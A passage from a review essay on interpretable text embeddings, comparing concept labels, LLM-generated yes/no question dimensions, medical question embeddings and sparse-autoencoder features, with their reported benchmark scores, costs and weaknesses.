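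They also explain that agreement between the classifiers is not enough, because it would be perfect even if every original dimension were named with an arbitrary English word, and those names would be worthless. So they had three graduate students sort texts into two classes after seeing only the top three concepts for each text. The random forest had misclassified half of the texts, so a student who always found the true class would agree with it only half the time. Higher agreement means that the concepts also conveyed the classifier's mistakes. Agreement was 85% and 80% for two news collections and 65% for each of the other two. With 20 texts or fewer per collection, 65% is compatible with guessing.

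The same test with embedding models as raters gave agreement between 53% and 90%. These raters only compared class names with concepts by cosine similarity, so they are no substitute for a judge who reads. But the test had a good control, in which Simhi and Markovitch assigned concepts from the same list to the original dimensions, and agreement was only 35% to 75%.

CES is most convincing as a way of comparing models. For "FC Barcelona", one model's top concepts were "Government of Spain", "Spanish people" and "Catalan culture", while two others had concepts about teams and sport. The first model's original vectors confirmed this, with "FC Barcelona" closer to "politics in Spain" than to "Miami Dolphins". For "Manhattan Project", the same model's list included "New York City nightlife", so contextual models can still confuse meanings when the context is only two words long.

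### Questions as dimensions

Category names are short, and a text's cosine similarity to a category's name shows only that the two are related. A yes/no question can be more specific. In a question-based embedding, each dimension holds the answer to a question such as "Does the text describe adverse drug reactions?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Experts wrote the questions in early clinical work, but language models now generate them.

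In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) predicted brain activity in three people listening to stories. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions in response to prompts that included a request to use its knowledge of neuroscience. Two smaller language models then answered every question for every stretch of ten words. The answers predicted brain activity 26% better than an established readable embedding with 985 features, 5% better than BERT and 7% worse than the best vectors from larger models. For one participant, the answers to 29 of the questions were enough to predict brain activity better than the 985-feature embedding.

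The method did less well at search. With 2,000 questions, its average score was 0.45, where 1 means that the right document always comes first. BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, scored 0.77, and combining the two scored 0.80. The answers can also be wrong. Benara and colleagues checked their models on 54 sets of questions with known answers, and accuracy on "Is the input about math research?" was near chance because the models also answered yes for texts from other quantitative fields.

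Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, cite the medical map of Jha and colleagues as an early attempt at the same goal. They found that questions from simple prompts are often too general, and that too many have the answer yes for nearly every text. Their program therefore sorts a large collection of texts into clusters and shows a language model some texts from one cluster, some from neighbouring clusters and some from elsewhere. The model has to write questions with the answer yes only for the first group. For whales and dolphins, "Does it live in water?" fails because of sharks, and "Is it a mammal?" because of giraffes. "Does the animal use echolocation to navigate and hunt?" works. The program then tries each question on other texts, scores it by

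share of yes answers inside the cluster − share of yes answers outside

and discards weak questions and near-duplicates.

Answering the questions is the expensive step. Sun and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4o-mini to answer 10,000 questions about 8.8 million texts would cost $244,551 at 2024 prices. They reduced the total to $41 by having the language model answer each question for only about 1,000 texts, then training a small classifier per question to imitate it. The classifiers reproduced 96% of the language model's answers. This figure may overstate how well they work, since the questions are meant to have the answer no for most texts, and a classifier that always answers no would also be right most of the time.

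Thousands of questions are too many to read. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, therefore arranged them in four levels. They split 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters and each cluster into five smaller ones, three times over. GPT-4o-mini wrote questions for the clusters on every level, which left 861 questions on the second level, 3,462 on the third and 13,914 on the fourth. The table compares average scores on a scale up to 100:

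| Embedding | Sentence similarity | Clustering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe vectors | 62.7 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
| Questions in the manner of Benara and colleagues | 65.2 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| Sun and colleagues, original | 77.6 | 35.5 | 30.0 |
| Sun and colleagues, rebuilt with 16,419 questions | 79.3 | 38.2 | 30.9 |
| Hierarchy, 861 questions | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| Hierarchy, 3,462 questions | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
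| Hierarchy, 13,914 questions | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| AnglE (unreadable dimensions) | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |

Using only a quarter of the 13,914 questions lowers scores only slightly, except in search. Search is also where all the question-based embeddings score far below AnglE, and even below BM25, which scored 43.2. The classifiers take an AnglE-type embedding as input, so the missing information was in the input but was lost in the answers. A good search result often depends on a detail that no question covers.

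The hierarchy is meant to shorten explanations. Oda and colleagues explain why two texts are similar by listing the questions answered "yes" for both, and they call the length of this list the cognitive load. They shorten the list by replacing each question with a more general one from the level above, as long as a "yes" to the specific question implies a "yes" to the general one. For many pairs of levels, a program that tests for such implications detected them for more than two thirds of the questions.

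Shortening the list of questions can make it less clear. For two texts about low blood pressure, a question about whether the information relates to "health or medical conditions" became "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?", which is vaguer and fits the texts less well. Nobody asked people whether the shorter lists helped them. Scores were highest when a 30% probability of yes was enough to count as "yes", but a reader who sees "yes" will assume a higher probability.

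### Medical questions that are similar but false

Tang and colleagues built their medical questions on the same principle. But in their best version, a 1 means that a question is among the most similar to the text, not that its answer is yes.

One example from Tang and colleagues is a patient with lung cancer and chest pain. The doctors first suspected a heart attack, but a CT scan found no blocked coronary artery and showed that the cancer had spread. The top questions included one about CT scans for cardiovascular conditions, which fits the note, and "Is there evidence of a bacterial infection affecting heart valves or cardiac tissue?" The answer to the second is no, as nothing in the note suggests an infection. Tang and colleagues describe these dimensions as precise and clinically informative, but a doctor who took the second question's high ranking to mean "yes" would wrongly diagnose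 an infection.

The rival methods did worse on the same note. Sun and colleagues' method returned questions such as "Does the article discuss medical conditions or treatments?" LDIR describes a text by its similarity to 500 reference texts, and its top three for the note included a horoscope for the star sign Cancer, so ambiguity was still a problem when representing whole texts.

### Features found first and named afterwards

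All these methods name their dimensions before scoring a text. A sparse autoencoder instead learns features from a language model's internal vectors, and these features are interpreted only afterwards. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) uses such features to describe texts. Llama 3.3 70B produces a vector for each word or word part, and an autoencoder converts each vector into values for 65,536 features. A feature's score for the text is its highest value anywhere in it. A language model names each feature by comparing phrases that activate it with phrases that don't.

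The autoencoder can help find texts by their properties. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", it found a text that contained a loop, "de la peur et de la peur et", while an ordinary embedding found a text about such loops. Across six collections, the autoencoder matched or beat the other search methods on property queries, and it did best on texts similar to its training data.

The strongest argument for discovered features is that they can reveal patterns no expert would have thought to put on a list of categories. Jiang and colleagues searched the training data of the model Tulu 3 for features that occur together unexpectedly, and found that answers to certain mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then showed that Tulu had learned this pattern and sometimes used the phrase in answers to programming problems too, especially problems with several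 parts and a named character.

But the feature labels are less reliable than the category names in a fixed list. When Jiang and colleagues compared texts in different tones, one of the features for an "organized" tone was labelled "Q/A transition points in educational content". For comparisons between models, they relabelled the top 200 features to reduce the effect of bad labels. About 4,000 features had no label, possibly because the company that trained the autoencoder had removed many harmful ones. Jiang and colleagues also note that these vectors are not designed for measuring similarity and take more computation than ordinary embeddings. However, finding differences between collections cost two to eight times less than with a language model alone.

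iBERT, which Anand, Alshomary and McKeown released in October 2025, builds the decomposition into the encoder itself. It represents each word or word part as a sparse mixture of learned sense vectors. These start without names too, so somebody still has to work out what each one stands for.

### Expert categories or discovered features?

The choice between a fixed list of dimensions and an autoencoder depends mainly on whether the user already knows what to look for. A hospital that wants to find every note about an adverse drug reaction needs a dimension for such reactions that means the same thing next year and in other hospitals, which a fixed list provides. An autoencoder may have no such feature, or may spread it over several, and a newly trained one would have a different set of features. A fixed list is less suitable for finding out what is strange about a collection of texts, because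 it can only return what is on it.

The two can also be combined. Jiang and colleagues sorted solutions to mathematics problems by style of reasoning, using only the 500 discovered features whose labels were closest to a topic they had chosen, "step by step reasoning". Questions written from clusters also fall between the two, because the texts determine what the questions are about but their wording is fixed before any text is scored.

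Few studies compare these methods directly. Jiang and colleagues tested their features against ordinary embeddings and language models, but not against questions or a fixed list. The tables of Tang and colleagues and of Oda and colleagues include no sparse autoencoder. The closest thing to a test of expert knowledge is the comparison between the medical questions and a version written without UMLS. On search, the medical questions scored 14.7 points more than the general questions of Sun and colleagues, but UMLS accounts for only about a quarter of this lead. The rest came from other changes, such as medical texts, a medical encoder and the new way of selecting questions. UMLS added less than one point on clustering and 5.3 points on sentence similarity, though the similarity test has only 100 pairs. The ordinary medical embedding on which the method relies still did better than the medical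 questions on similarity and on search, where it scored 49.4 compared with 41.1.

A program can also categorize a single medical term in a sentence without category scores. In the system that Columbia DBMI describes, a language model first clarifies what an expression means in context, and a second step matches it to established medical terminology. Once a program has linked "RA" to the concept for rheumatoid arthritis, it can look up the semantic type in UMLS instead of computing a "Disease or Syndrome" score. Garcia-Olano and colleagues did the reverse, using category probabilities to help decide which concept an ambiguous term refers to. The scores are probably more useful for this, and for categorizing terms too new to be in any vocabulary.
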